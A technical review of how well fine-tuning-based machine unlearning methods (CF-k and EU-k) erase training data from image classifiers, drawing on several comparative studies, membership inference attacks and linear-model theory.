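A larger k helps in the confusion test because more layers can change the features. With k = 10, the nine layers below the output can separate a mislabelled cat's features from those of the dogs, if the frozen layers still supply enough information to tell them apart. With k = 50, the trainable layers start much earlier in the network and can undo more of the damage. This explanation fits the improvement from CF-10 to CF-50 on both datasets, but the error counts alone don't show where in the network the wrong labels are stored.

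### Accuracy and the choice of k

The wrong labels involve only two classes, so Goel and colleagues could check for unintended harm by measuring the error on the other classes (eight in CIFAR-10 and 98 in CIFAR-100). Their appendix shows that this error hardly changed as k grew. CF-k starts from weights that already classify images from these classes well and keeps training on them, so its accuracy on them is unlikely to fall.

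Overall test accuracy would be harder to interpret here, as it was in class removal, but forgetting should push it in the opposite direction. The original model has learnt to confuse two classes, and unlearning should correct this, so more forgetting should lower the error on new images of those classes. A method could then improve overall accuracy even if it made the model slightly less accurate on the other classes.

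Training for longer helped less than increasing k, because most of CF-k's forgetting on CIFAR-10 happened in the first six epochs. If CF-10 falls well short of the retrained model, as it did on both datasets, training more layers works better than training the same ten for longer.

Training the extra layers also takes fairly little computation in principle. If every layer of ResNet-110 takes about the same amount of work, the formula for computation per epoch implies that CF-10 needs about 20% of the computation for full retraining and CF-50 about 32%. Measured savings were smaller in the five-class experiment. On CIFAR-100, going from k = 10 to k = 50 raised the share of the gap closed from 21% to 93%, which could justify the extra 12 percentage points of computation.

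Goel and colleagues concluded that developers can trade forgetting against computing time by changing k, with little effect on accuracy. They tested this on only two related datasets of small images and one family of networks, although they did vary the regularisation of the original models (the measures that discourage memorisation during training). They offered EU-k and CF-k as baselines for analysing unlearning, but did not guarantee that a given k removes enough to satisfy a legal request. Later researchers have kept using both methods as baselines. Hsu and colleagues, for example, included them in a 2026 comparison, following the code that Goel and colleagues released.

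## Did later comparisons and stronger attacks confirm the forgetting?

Later comparisons mostly did not confirm the forgetting for CF-k: the forget set was often about as recognisable after CF-k as before. EU-k forgot more and came close to full retraining in some tests, but its results depended heavily on the dataset and the network. Researchers also developed stronger membership inference attacks that fit a separate test to each sample, and CF-k offered most samples almost no protection against them.

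### Training only the last block

Kurmanji and colleagues tested both methods on ResNet-18 and on All-CNN, a network built from convolutional layers. They had pretrained every network on other images. For both methods, they froze all but the last block of each network. CF-k ran for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. EU-k reset the last block to its pretrained weights and trained it with the same settings as full retraining.

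They ran the Interclass Confusion test at two sizes. The small version used five CIFAR-10 classes with 100 training images each, and swapped the labels of 50 images in each of two classes. The larger version used all ten classes and swapped 2,000 labels in each of the two. On Lacuna-10, a dataset of celebrity faces, they swapped 200 in each. The table shows how many unseen images from the two classes each model assigned to the other class, averaged over three runs.

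| Data and network | Original | Full fine-tuning | CF-k | EU-k | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes, ResNet | 92.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 | 63.3 | 18.3 |
| Five classes, All-CNN | 80.7 | 67.3 | 76.3 | 68.7 | 11.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 356.0 | 255.0 | 267.3 | 53.0 | 31.3 |
| CIFAR-10, All-CNN | 348.7 | 223.7 | 294.0 | 63.7 | 23.7 |
| Lacuna-10, ResNet | 46.0 | 15.7 | 27.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Lacuna-10, All-CNN | 56.3 | 9.0 | 31.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

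In the small ResNet test, CF-k closed 9% of the gap between the original and retrained models, and EU-k closed 39%. In the larger ResNet tests, EU-k closed 93% of the gap on CIFAR-10 and 96% on Lacuna-10, compared with 27% and 40% for CF-k. The paper's main text gives only the small test, which makes EU-k look weaker than it was in the larger ones. Full fine-tuning beat CF-k in every test.

EU-k also damaged accuracy in the small test, especially on All-CNN. After unlearning, that network misclassified 28% of the retained images, which it had just trained on. Its test error rose from 37% to 52%, whereas full retraining lowered it to 24%. By then, the two confused classes had only 50 correctly labelled images each from which to relearn a whole block. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, All-CNN's test error after EU-k was 17.7%, slightly above the 16.4% for retraining.

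Those counts are for new images. After CF-k on CIFAR-10, both networks still gave every mislabelled image its wrong label. EU-k changed 96% of these labels on ResNet and 88% on All-CNN, and retraining changed at least 98% on both. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, CF-50 closed 93% of the gap to retraining on the mislabelled images.

Kurmanji and colleagues call the last block "block4", which in ResNet-18 usually means the last four convolutional layers, with about three-quarters of the network's weights. If that is the meaning here, CF-k kept every wrong label even though most of the weights could change.

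### Whole classes and parts of classes

After CF-k on CIFAR-10, Kurmanji and colleagues' ResNet still recognised more than 99.9% of the deleted class's training images, even though removing a whole class should have been easier. EU-k left it recognising only about 1%. In Goel and colleagues' earlier experiment, CF-1 had cut recognition of a deleted class to 18.3%.

Even EU-k failed at class removal on Lacuna-10, where each class is one celebrity. After EU-k, the ResNet misclassified only 4% of the removed person's images, compared with almost 100% after retraining the whole network. All-CNN misclassified 77% on average, but the rate varied widely between runs.

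Kurmanji and colleagues also removed 100 images of one class and kept the rest of that class in the retain set. The next table shows the accuracy of their simple loss-based attack in distinguishing forgotten CIFAR-10 images from unseen ones, where chance is 50%.

| Forget set and network | Original | CF-k | EU-k | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class, ResNet | 71.1% | 75.7% | 54.2% | 49.3% |
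| Whole class, All-CNN | 71.4% | 72.9% | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| 100 images, ResNet | 65.3% | 65.0% | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| 100 images, All-CNN | 68.7% | 69.7% | 66.0% | 51.3% |

These figures come from the detailed tables in the paper's appendix. The summary table in the main text appears to have the two All-CNN columns swapped.

CF-k gave no protection in any row, and the attack became slightly more accurate after class removal. One likely reason is that the network still had the removed images memorized, while its confidence on unseen images of the same class fell, which would widen the difference in loss that the attack relies on.

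EU-k resisted the attack well in three of the four cases. In the fourth, with 100 images and All-CNN, it left the attack nearly as accurate as before. All-CNN misclassified 0.3% of the forgotten images, compared with about 27% for the retrained model. ResNet came closer to retraining, misclassifying 14% of the forgotten images in one set of runs and 24% in another, while the retrained models misclassified about 29% and 30%. EU-k also raised ResNet's test error by two to four percentage points compared with retraining.

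Kurmanji and colleagues suggest that this contrast may arise because a network stores information about a class and information about single images in different places. The smaller removal is the more relevant test for deletion requests, because one person's photographs rarely make up a whole class.

The time savings were modest. EU-k ran 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as full retraining, and CF-k ran 2.9 to 3.6 times as fast. On CIFAR-10, CF-k had no real speed advantage over full fine-tuning, which ran 3.0 to 3.8 times as fast as full retraining and usually forgot at least as much as CF-k.

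### A separate attack for each sample

The simple attack makes many mistakes because it applies the same loss threshold to every image, although some are much harder to classify than others. It can mistake a typical photograph of a dog for a training sample, since such a photograph gets a low loss even from a network that wasn't trained on it. It can also miss an unusual photograph that was used in training, because its loss may still be fairly high.

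LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, avoids this by comparing each image only with itself, across many models. Kurmanji and colleagues adapted it to unlearning and found that CF-k rarely improved on the privacy of the original model. EU-k sometimes helped, but only slightly and unreliably. Hayes and colleagues then built a similar attack, U-LiRA, and used it for a more detailed study. For a given image, it works as follows:

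1. Train many "shadow" models on random parts of the data, so that some have seen the image and others have not.
2. Put the image in the forget set of models that have seen it, and run the unlearning method on them.
3. Record the probability p that each model gives to the image's correct label, and convert it to a score s = log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models that unlearned the image, and another to the scores from models that never saw it.
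5. Compute the score that the model under attack gives to the image, and check which distribution makes that score more likely.

If the two distributions have densities N_f (forgotten) and N_u (unseen), the attacker's estimate of the probability that the model once trained on the image is

N_f(s) / (N_f(s) + N_u(s)).

The attacker guesses "forgotten" if the estimated probability that the model unlearned the sample exceeds one half. Suppose a photograph's scores average 5 across models that unlearned it and 2 across models never trained on it, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. A score of 4 then implies a probability of about 82%. If unlearning worked perfectly, the two distributions would coincide and the estimate would always be 50%.

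Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 models, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set. They ran each unlearning method on every model with 40 different forget sets, each containing 200 images from one class. This gave 10,240 unlearned models per method, half for building the attack and half as targets. For every image in the class, 128 shadow models had unlearned it and 128 had never been trained on it.

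Before unlearning, both U-LiRA and the simple attack were right more than 78% of the time. The two best methods, neither of them CF-k or EU-k, cut the simple attack's accuracy to below 55%, which looks like near-perfect protection. But against these methods, U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times larger than the simple attack's.

CF-k did far worse. Hayes and colleagues compared the attacker's estimate before and after unlearning for each of the 5,000 images in the class, averaging over 100 target models. The change was close to zero for most images, so CF-k gave them almost no extra protection.

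CF-k also increased the risk for a considerable share of the retained images. Hayes and colleagues consider this expected because further training on the retain set gives the network more chance to overfit those images. One person's deletion request could therefore make people whose data was retained easier to identify.

They caution that CF-k may behave differently at other values of k. As in the earlier comparison, they trained only the last block, both to balance forgetting against accuracy and to match the earlier settings. They tried runs of one, two, five and ten epochs, all much shorter than the roughly 30 in Goel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Their study is also not fully independent of the earlier comparison, since Jamie Hayes and Eleni Triantafillou worked on both.

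The original models may also have been unusually easy to attack. They were trained on only 25,000 images without augmentation and reached 73% test accuracy, well below what is usual for CIFAR-10. Models trained on all the data with augmentation would probably memorise less. That could lower the risk before unlearning, but it wouldn't explain why CF-k left the risk unchanged.

U-LiRA can also underestimate what remains in a model, because it assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, and unlearning can distort that distribution. For one CIFAR-10 image, the attack was right only 50.1% of the time, but 55.6% when Hayes and colleagues replaced the normal curves with more flexible ones. Correcting this weakness could not improve CF-k's results, because a better attack could only find more traces.

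Such an attack requires thousands of models and knowledge of the training procedure, so few real attackers could carry it out. Hayes and colleagues use it to approximate the worst case. They also found that the simple attack ranked the methods in a similar order, so it can help to compare methods even if it understates the risk that each one leaves.

### Small changes to the forgotten images

Hsu and colleagues looked for traces both in the forgotten images and around them. They removed half of the images in one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, using k = 5. They pretrained none of the networks, so EU-k began from a truly random reset.

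| Measure | Original | CF-k | EU-k | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the forget set | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 9.5% |
| Test accuracy | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| Failure rate of a simple attack | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 22.5% |
| Epochs to relearn the forget set | – | 1.0 | 4.3 | 17.3 |

The last row gives how many epochs of further training it took to bring a model's loss on the forget set within 5% of the original model's. A short relearning time suggests that the model still held much of the information. CF-k took one epoch and EU-k about four, compared with 17 for a model that had never been trained on the images.

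EU-k did much worse here than in Kurmanji and colleagues' attack on ResNet, even though both tests removed only part of a class. Too little training can't be the whole explanation. Hsu and colleagues gave the reset layers only 10 epochs to relearn, but that was enough to bring the network's test accuracy within half a percentage point of the retrained model's, and the network still recognised 98.9% of the forget set.

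Hsu and colleagues then added small random changes to the forgotten images. If x′ is a changed copy of an image with label y, they define residual knowledge as

r = Pr[unlearned model labels x′ as y] / Pr[retrained model labels x′ as y],

estimated from 100 changed copies of each image and averaged over the forget set. If the unlearned model recognises 90 copies of an image and the retrained model recognises 60, then r = 1.5 for that image. An average above 1 means that the unlearned model recognises the surroundings of the forgotten images better than a model that never trained on them.

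The ratio for CF-k stayed high, close to the original model's. This adds little evidence against CF-k, because the network still classified every unchanged forget-set image correctly, and a network that classifies an image correctly will usually do the same for a copy with barely visible noise. The measure is more useful for methods that pass the ordinary tests.

Under RURK, the method Hsu and colleagues propose, the ratio stayed near 1 for very small changes and fell for larger ones. It behaved much the same way under EU-k. EU-k therefore looks much better on this measure than on relearning time or the simple attack, but Hsu and colleagues still conclude that it leaves traces in the earlier layers.

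A ratio slightly above 1 would be weak evidence in any case. Even two networks trained separately on the same data classify some altered images differently, and Hsu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such differences can persist even when a method has a formal guarantee of approximate unlearning. The ratio may also rise because one network is more robust to noise than the other.

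### A benchmark of 18 methods

Poorly chosen settings could explain some of these failures, so Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, tuned every method before comparing them. They tested 18 methods on nine combinations of dataset and network, using ResNet-18 on five image datasets and TinyViT, a small network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on four of them. The forget set was a random 10% of the training data, and they ran every method on ten original models trained from different starting weights.

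For each method and combination, they tried 300 settings and kept the one that came closest to the retrained model in accuracy while resisting a simple attack. They then measured how far the accuracy of the unlearned model deviated from that of the retrained one:

deviation = |R_u/R_r − 1| + |F_u/F_r − 1| + |T_u/T_r − 1|,

where R, F and T are the accuracies on the retain, forget and test sets, u marks the unlearned model and r the retrained one. Zero is a perfect match.

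CF-k ranked 14th of 18 on both this measure and resistance to the attack. EU-k ranked 16th and 15th. CF-k failed to produce ten usable models in two of the nine combinations, and EU-k failed in four. Full fine-tuning was in the best group for accuracy in eight of the nine combinations and for resistance to the attack in six.

The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 show how large the difference could be. EU-k has no usable result there.

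| Model | Accuracy on forget set | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Speed relative to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 56% | 73% | – |
| CF-k | 83% | 56% | 63% | 5.9× |
| Full fine-tuning | 55% | 54% | 50% | 5.2× |
| Retrained | 55% | 55% | 49% | 1× |

Unlike in most of the earlier tests, CF-k did forget something here, closing about a third of the gap in forget-set accuracy. Full fine-tuning closed the whole gap and was only slightly slower. The same basic method had forgotten almost nothing with Kurmanji and colleagues' fixed settings, so how a developer trains the network can matter as much as which layers change.

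This is close to a best case for fine-tuning, because the search for settings targeted the retrained model's accuracy, and a developer who had that model would not need to unlearn anything. Cadet and colleagues ran U-LiRA only on the methods that did best in the main ranking, so they tested CF-k and EU-k only with the simple attack. On CIFAR-100, that attack flagged 10% of the forget set as training data for all ten retrained ResNets, although none of those models had been trained on the images.

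Several higher-ranked methods also train on the retain set, but first disturb weights throughout the network. Convolution-Transpose transposes the weights of the convolutional layers before training, and was in the best group for resistance to the attack in all nine combinations. Repeated-Noise-Injection resets the final layer, as EU-1 does, then keeps adding noise to other layers during training. Both methods come from a 2023 unlearning competition. According to Hayes and colleagues, many of its top entries were variations on CF-k and EU-k.

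### When the forget set is incomplete

All these tests assume that the developer knows exactly which samples to remove. In practice, a company that discovers wrong labels or poisoned images in its data can rarely be sure it has found them all. Those it misses stay in the retain set, so CF-k and EU-k train on the same kind of faulty data whose effects they are supposed to remove. Researchers call repairing a model after such a discovery "corrective unlearning".

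The effect on wrong labels is easy to calculate. Suppose a class has n correctly labelled images and m mislabelled ones, and the developer finds a share q of the mislabelled ones. The share of wrong labels among the retained images of that class is then

(1 − q)m / (n + (1 − q)m).

In Kurmanji and colleagues' small confusion test, n and m were both 50. Finding half of the errors would leave 25 wrong labels among 75 images, or one in three, and finding 80% would leave one in six. Most of the remaining labels would be correct, so a network might still learn a reasonable boundary between the classes, but it could also memorise the remaining errors as exceptions.

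Poisoned images can be harder to unlearn. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark to some training images and gives them all the same wrong label, so the network learns to assign that label to anything with the mark. Correctly labelled images don't carry the mark, so if the developer finds 90% of the poisoned images, the remaining 10% are the only marked images in the retain set, and they all still train the network to give the wrong label.

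A model fully retrained on the same retain set could learn the backdoor again, so it is no longer a good standard of success. CF-k and EU-k have a further disadvantage because their frozen layers may already contain features that respond to the mark. CF-k also starts with later layers that connect those features to the wrong label.

Ignoring the forget set is also a drawback here, because the poisoned images the developer has found show what the fault looks like. Training the network to stop mislabeling them might also weaken its response to the mark in images the developer missed.

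Deletion requests can run into a similar problem. If a person asks a company to remove one photograph but the retain set contains near-copies of it, further training will keep reinforcing much of what the network learnt from the original.

### How the settings differ

The studies used different networks, layers, forget sets and lengths of training, so their results for "CF-k" and "EU-k" come from several different procedures. The original models also differed in how closely they fitted their training data. In most of the later tests, the models classified nearly every training image correctly before unlearning began, so further training had few errors to correct.

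| Study | Layers trained | Training images | Epochs | Training error of the original model | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Last 1, 10 or 50 of 110 | 40,000 | About 30 for CF-k and 62 for EU-k on CIFAR-10 | Varied with regularisation | Confusion test |
| Kurmanji and colleagues, small test | Last block | 500 | 10 for CF-k, as many as retraining for EU-k | 0% on ResNet, 1.5% on All-CNN | Confusion test |
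| Kurmanji and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Last block | 40,000 | 10 for CF-k, as many as retraining for EU-k | 0% | Confusion test, simple attack, removal of a class or 100 images |
| Hayes and colleagues | Last block | 25,000 | 1, 2, 5 or 10, chosen by search | Test error of 27% | U-LiRA on 200 images of one class |
| Hsu and colleagues | Output layer and last two residual blocks | 50,000 | 10 for both | 0% | Simple attack, relearning time and altered images after removal of half a class |
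| Cadet and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Last k layers, with tuned settings | 42,500 | Tuned | 2% | Accuracy and simple attack after removal of a random 10% |

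## When does further training erase a sample, and what makes it erase more?

Further training erases little from a model that already fits the retain set, because training changes the weights in response to errors and such a model makes almost none. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a linear regression model fits its data exactly, fine-tuning it on the retain set removes nothing. Deep networks often forget more than this theory predicts. Developers can increase forgetting by limiting memorisation in the original training, or by shrinking, resetting or disturbing weights during unlearning.

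### A model with no errors left to correct

Linear regression predicts a number w · x, where x lists the features of an input and w holds one weight per feature. Ding and colleagues study overparameterised models, which have more weights than training samples and can therefore fit every target exactly. For a retain set of n samples, the average squared error and its gradient (its slope with respect to the weights) are

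L(w) = (1/n) Σ (w · x_i − y_i)²

∇L(w) = (2/n) Σ (w · x_i − y_i) x_i.

Fine-tuning moves the weights against this gradient. The original model fits every sample exactly, so each error w · x_i − y_i is zero, and so is the gradient. The weights therefore don't change, even with more epochs or a higher learning rate, and the model still exactly predicts the target of every sample it was meant to forget.

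Suppose a linear model is trained from zero weights on a retained input (1, 0) and a forgotten input (0, 1), both with target 1. Its weights become (1, 1). Fine-tuning on the retained input alone leaves them unchanged, so the model still predicts 1 for the forgotten input. Retraining from zero on the retained input alone gives weights (1, 0), which predict 0 for the forgotten input. Both models fit the retained input perfectly, so accuracy on the retain set doesn't show whether the forgotten sample's influence has been removed.

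In this example, an imperfect fit would not help fine-tuning erase the sample. If the original weights were (0.9, 0.9), fine-tuning would correct the first weight and end at (1, 0.9). Each step adds a multiple of the retained input, (1, 0), to the weights, so the second weight never changes.

Real images share features, so a more realistic example has a retained input (1, 1, 0) and a forgotten input (0, 1, 1), again with target 1. Training from zero on both ends at the smallest weights that fit them, (1/3, 2/3, 1/3). Fine-tuning again changes nothing. Retraining on the retained input alone gives (1/2, 1/2, 0), which predicts 1/2 for the forgotten input because the model has learnt a weight of 1/2 for the shared feature. Ding and colleagues prove that the fine-tuned model keeps zero error on the forget set however many features the two sets share.

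They found nearly the same result when they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for ten epochs. After the removal of random CIFAR-10 images, the network misclassified 0.18% of them, compared with 5.80% for a retrained model. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.11% and 24.75%. Removing a whole CIFAR-10 class raised the error on it to 8.36%, still far from the 100% of retraining but more than the zero that the theory predicts. (The paper's first table appears to swap two columns, which makes fine-tuning look ruinous for retained accuracy. The fuller table gives 99.92%.)

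### Weight decay and resets

Weight decay does act on the forgotten weight, but slowly. With learning rate η and decay λ, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. The retained weights shrink too, but this creates an error on the retained samples, and training pushes those weights back up. Nothing pushes the forgotten weight back, so after T steps it has shrunk by a factor of

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, derive the same kind of product in their analysis of unlearning with random labels.

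The effect is small with the settings that Goel and colleagues used for CF-k on CIFAR-10. After the removal of 4,000 of the 40,000 training images, one epoch takes 563 batches of 64, so 30 epochs take 16,890 steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.00005, the forgotten weight shrinks by only 0.8%. Their momentum of 0.9 makes the steps effectively ten times longer, which raises the figure to about 8%. The true figure is slightly lower because their learning rate was below 0.01 for much of each cycle.

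In the example with a shared feature, an 8% decay would lower the prediction for the forgotten input from 1 to 0.96, while retraining lowers it to 0.5. Halving the forgotten data's influence would take about 246 epochs, four times as many as full retraining. CF-1 and EU-1 should end at the same weights if both train for long enough, but that could take hundreds of epochs.

Resetting a weight removes its old value at once. If a developer sets both weights in the first example to zero and trains on the retained input, the result is (1, 0), the same as in full retraining. Starting from random weights (a, b) gives (1, b), where b is unrelated to the forgotten sample. EU-k resets the layers it retrains, while CF-k starts from their trained weights, which can explain why EU-k usually forgot more in the later comparisons. In a deep network, EU-k still forgets incompletely because some layers stay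 frozen.

### What deep networks add

Linear regression also shows what further training needs in order to change the prediction for a forgotten input x_f. One step on the retain set changes that prediction by

−(2η/n) Σ r_i (x_i · x_f),

where r_i is the current error on retained sample i. A retained sample has an effect only if the model makes an error on it and its features overlap with those of the forgotten sample. For a small step in a deep network, the same formula holds approximately if each input is replaced by the slopes of the network's output with respect to its weights.

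The direction of the change also matters. Errors on retained cats tend to raise the score for "cat", which counteracts a planted wrong label but reinforces the label of an ordinary cat photograph.

Deep networks rarely reach a loss of exactly zero, so some gradient usually remains even after the network classifies every training image correctly. The usual classification loss always has a gradient, but it can be small. For an image whose correct class has a probability of 0.999, the gradient with respect to that class's score is only 0.001 in size. Augmentation can add to the gradient because it produces altered copies of retained images that the network may not fit as well.

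Random batches add noise to each step, but in an exactly fitted linear model every batch has zero gradient, so this noise disappears. In a deep network, the remaining errors differ from batch to batch and keep moving the weights. A high learning rate enlarges these movements and can temporarily worsen the fit, which creates new errors to correct. This process may erase memorised exceptions, because no retained image helps to restore them.

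### Do the published results fit this explanation?

The results of Goel and colleagues' confusion test partly fit this theory, although they did not design the test to check it and the explanation here is inferred from their counts. They mislabelled half of the training images in each of two classes. On CIFAR-10, the original model had learnt only about three-quarters of the wrong labels. Correct and wrong labels were equally common in these classes, so the model had probably also failed to fit about a quarter of the correctly labelled images. Those images were in the retain set, where they could produce large gradients. On CIFAR-100, the model had learnt almost all of the wrong labels, which suggests that it had few errors left to correct.

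The next table shows how much of the gap between the original and retrained models CF-k closed on the mislabelled images, after six epochs and after the full run (30 epochs on CIFAR-10, 62 on CIFAR-100).

| Data and method | Wrong labels learnt by original model | Gap closed after 6 epochs | Gap closed after full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CF-10 | 75% | 60% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10, CF-50 | 75% | 86% | 93% |
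| CIFAR-100, CF-10 | 99% | 11% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100, CF-50 | 99% | 81% | 93% |

As expected, CF-10 forgot a lot where the original model fitted its data imperfectly, and little where it fitted them almost perfectly. Most of the forgetting on CIFAR-10 also happened early, when the retained images would have had the largest errors.

CF-50 on CIFAR-100 does not fit the linear theory. It started from the same nearly perfect fit as CF-10, yet closed 81% of the gap in six epochs. Weight decay can't explain this, because six epochs would have shrunk a weight by less than 2%. Small movements in 50 layers may add up to a much larger change in the features, which would destroy memorised exceptions while training on the retained images preserves performance on the rest of the task. Goel and colleagues' counts can't confirm this, but they show that a good fit to the training data doesn't always prevent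 forgetting.

The later comparisons are also mixed. CF-k failed in Kurmanji and colleagues' larger confusion test and in Hsu and colleagues' experiment, which agrees with the theory because the original models had fitted every training image. But full fine-tuning succeeded in Cadet and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, contrary to the theory, even though the original model had fitted 98% of its training data. Cadet and colleagues may have found a learning rate high enough to disturb the fit when they searched for settings.

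Zuo and colleagues report another exception. Their original ResNet-18 classified nearly 100% of the forget set correctly. When they removed a random 5% of CIFAR-10, CF-5 lowered that figure to 86.5% and EU-5 to 90.7%, compared with 84.8% for retraining. The paper may have swapped the labels of the two methods, but both forgot a substantial amount either way. Accuracy on the retain set also fell, to only 92% for CF-10 after the removal of 20% of the data, so the training had evidently moved the network away from its original fit.

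The optimiser may have contributed. Zuo and colleagues used Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so very small gradients can still produce steps of normal length. The argument that a small gradient means little movement therefore doesn't hold. But Adam alone is not enough. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* also used it and found that after plain fine-tuning, a network could still relearn the forget set quickly.

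The quality of the original fit therefore explains part, but not all, of the disagreement between studies. The number of trainable layers, the learning rate and the optimiser also affect how far the weights move. An experiment that varied only the original fit would test the explanation more directly.

### Training the original model to memorise less

If close fitting makes a sample hard to erase, a developer can try to limit memorisation before any deletion request arrives. Goel and colleagues tested two common ways to do this. CutMix pastes a patch of one training image onto another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each covers, so the network trains less often on unmixed images. Early stopping ends training sooner, in this case after half the usual number of epochs, so the network memorises less.

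Both measures greatly reduced the number of wrong labels the original model memorised, though it confused new images of the two classes about as often as before. With the two combined, EU-10 forgot almost as much as EU-50 did on an ordinarily trained model. If every layer takes the same amount of work, using EU-10 instead of EU-50 lowers the computation per epoch from about 64% of full training to 39%. Goel and colleagues show these results only for EU-k, so the benefit for CF-k is still a prediction.

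The effect on accuracy depended on the measure. The table gives the error on new images from the classes without wrong labels.

| Original training | CIFAR-10: original | CIFAR-10: after EU-10 | CIFAR-100: original | CIFAR-100: after EU-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5% | 6.6% | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| Early stopping | 7.9% | 7.9% | 33.1% | 33.2% |
| CutMix | 5.8% | 5.7% | 27.3% | 28.6% |
| Both | 8.0% | 7.1% | 30.0% | 31.2% |

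CutMix improved accuracy on both datasets, so a developer might want it even if they never plan to unlearn. Early stopping lowered accuracy by up to 1.4 percentage points. Unlearning can undo part of CutMix's gain. On CIFAR-100, the error rose from 27.3% to 30.4% after EU-50, while full retraining with CutMix reached 26.7%. Goel and colleagues attribute such losses to not using CutMix during unlearning.

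Some images need more forgetting than others, whatever the training procedure. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, use a memorisation score that compares two probabilities:

score = Pr[correct after training with the sample] − Pr[correct after training without it].

If models classify a photograph correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 30% of the time otherwise, its score is the difference, 0.65. A typical photograph has a score near zero, so unlearning it hardly needs to change the model's prediction. Tang and Khanna expect samples with high scores to be harder to unlearn because they are often atypical. The linear formula suggests that training on retained photographs barely changes the model's prediction for an atypical one because it overlaps little with them.

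They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method designed to find weights where the loss stays low under any small change. At each step, it estimates which small change to the weights would raise the loss most, and computes the gradient at the changed weights. SAM reduces memorisation of noisy labels in ordinary training, so it might also leave less for unlearning to remove.

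To compare methods, Tang and Khanna multiply three factors:

score = (1 − (R_r − R_u)) × (1 − (F_u − F_r)) × (1 − (T_r − T_u)),

where R, F and T are again accuracies on the retain, forget and test sets, for the retrained (r) and unlearned (u) models. A score of 100% corresponds to a match with retraining, but a method can also gain points by making the model worse on the forget set than retraining would.

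Using SAM in the original training gave mixed results. On CIFAR-100, a mild adaptive version raised the average score of NegGrad+ from 81.8% to 84.8%, while standard SAM lowered it to 72.8%. Using SAM during unlearning helped more consistently. These results don't cover CF-k or EU-k, but the drop to 72.8% suggests that a method known to reduce memorisation doesn't always make unlearning easier.

### Shrinking weights that the retain set does not need

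Jia and colleagues (2023) proposed making a network sparse, which means setting many of its weights to zero. A developer can prune weights before unlearning or add a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes them towards zero. The usual penalty, L1, is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. It subtracts the same amount from every weight, whatever its size, whereas weight decay subtracts a fixed proportion of each weight, so the weights never quite reach zero.

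In the example with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), a penalty with a coefficient of 0.0005 lowers the forgotten weight from 1 to 0 in 20,000 steps, or about 36 epochs of 563 batches, at the same learning rate and momentum as before. Weight decay with the same coefficient would leave 37% of the weight after that many steps. The retained weight settles at 0.99975, where the gradient of its error cancels the gradient of the penalty.

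A larger coefficient would work faster but reduce accuracy on the retain set. In a deep network, a penalty can also remove weights that the network rarely uses for retained images but still needs. Tang and Khanna tested L1-sparse fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and got an average score of 62.0%, well below the 81.8% for NegGrad+. They left plain fine-tuning out of this comparison, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty added.

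*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* describes a different way to weaken the old weights. At each step, training keeps a fraction α of each weight and mixes in a small amount of a new random value:

θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_random − η∇L(θ).

With α = 0.9999, each step removes only 0.01% of a weight's old value, but the effect compounds. If 35,000 CIFAR images remain and each batch contains 128, then 100 epochs take about 27,400 steps and leave roughly 6% of any old weight that training on the retain set doesn't restore. The method amounts to a gradual reset and needs no access to the forget set.

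The experiments measured how slowly a network relearned the forget set by adding up its error on that set over 100 epochs. Plain fine-tuning scored 4.3, the version with random values 31.1, and full retraining 44.9. The slower relearning suggests that the random values helped remove information that plain fine-tuning left in place. The random-value version's accuracy stayed close to retraining's in nearly all tests, but some competing methods resisted a membership inference attack slightly better. Other researchers add noise so they can prove a formal guarantee, which requires stronger conditions.

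### Masking weights before fine-tuning

Ding and colleagues suggest removing the part of the original weights that comes from the forgotten samples before fine-tuning. In a linear model, a developer can set to zero every weight that only those samples use. Weights for shared features are harder to handle because the retained samples need them too.

| Procedure | Final weights | Prediction for forgotten input |
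|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the original model | (1/3, 2/3, 1/3) | 1 |
| Set the third weight to zero, then fine-tune | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 2/3 |
| Set the second and third weights to zero, then fine-tune | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 1/3 |
| Fine-tune while training the forgotten input towards 0 | (2/3, 1/3, −1/3) | 0 |
| Retrain from zero | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 |

All five models predict 1 for the retained input. Keeping the shared weight leaves a trace of the forgotten sample, because that weight is 2/3 instead of 1/2. An L1 penalty would also leave a trace, since it would drive the third weight to zero but keep the second near 2/3. The remaining difference isn't negligible in this small example, though Ding and colleagues treat it as such under their assumptions.

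Discarding the shared weight avoids that trace, but the model must then relearn the feature. Fine-tuning can restore the feature completely if it uses enough of the retain set. Ding and colleagues prove that accuracy drops when the fine-tuning samples don't represent all the retained data, so they recommend keeping shared weights.

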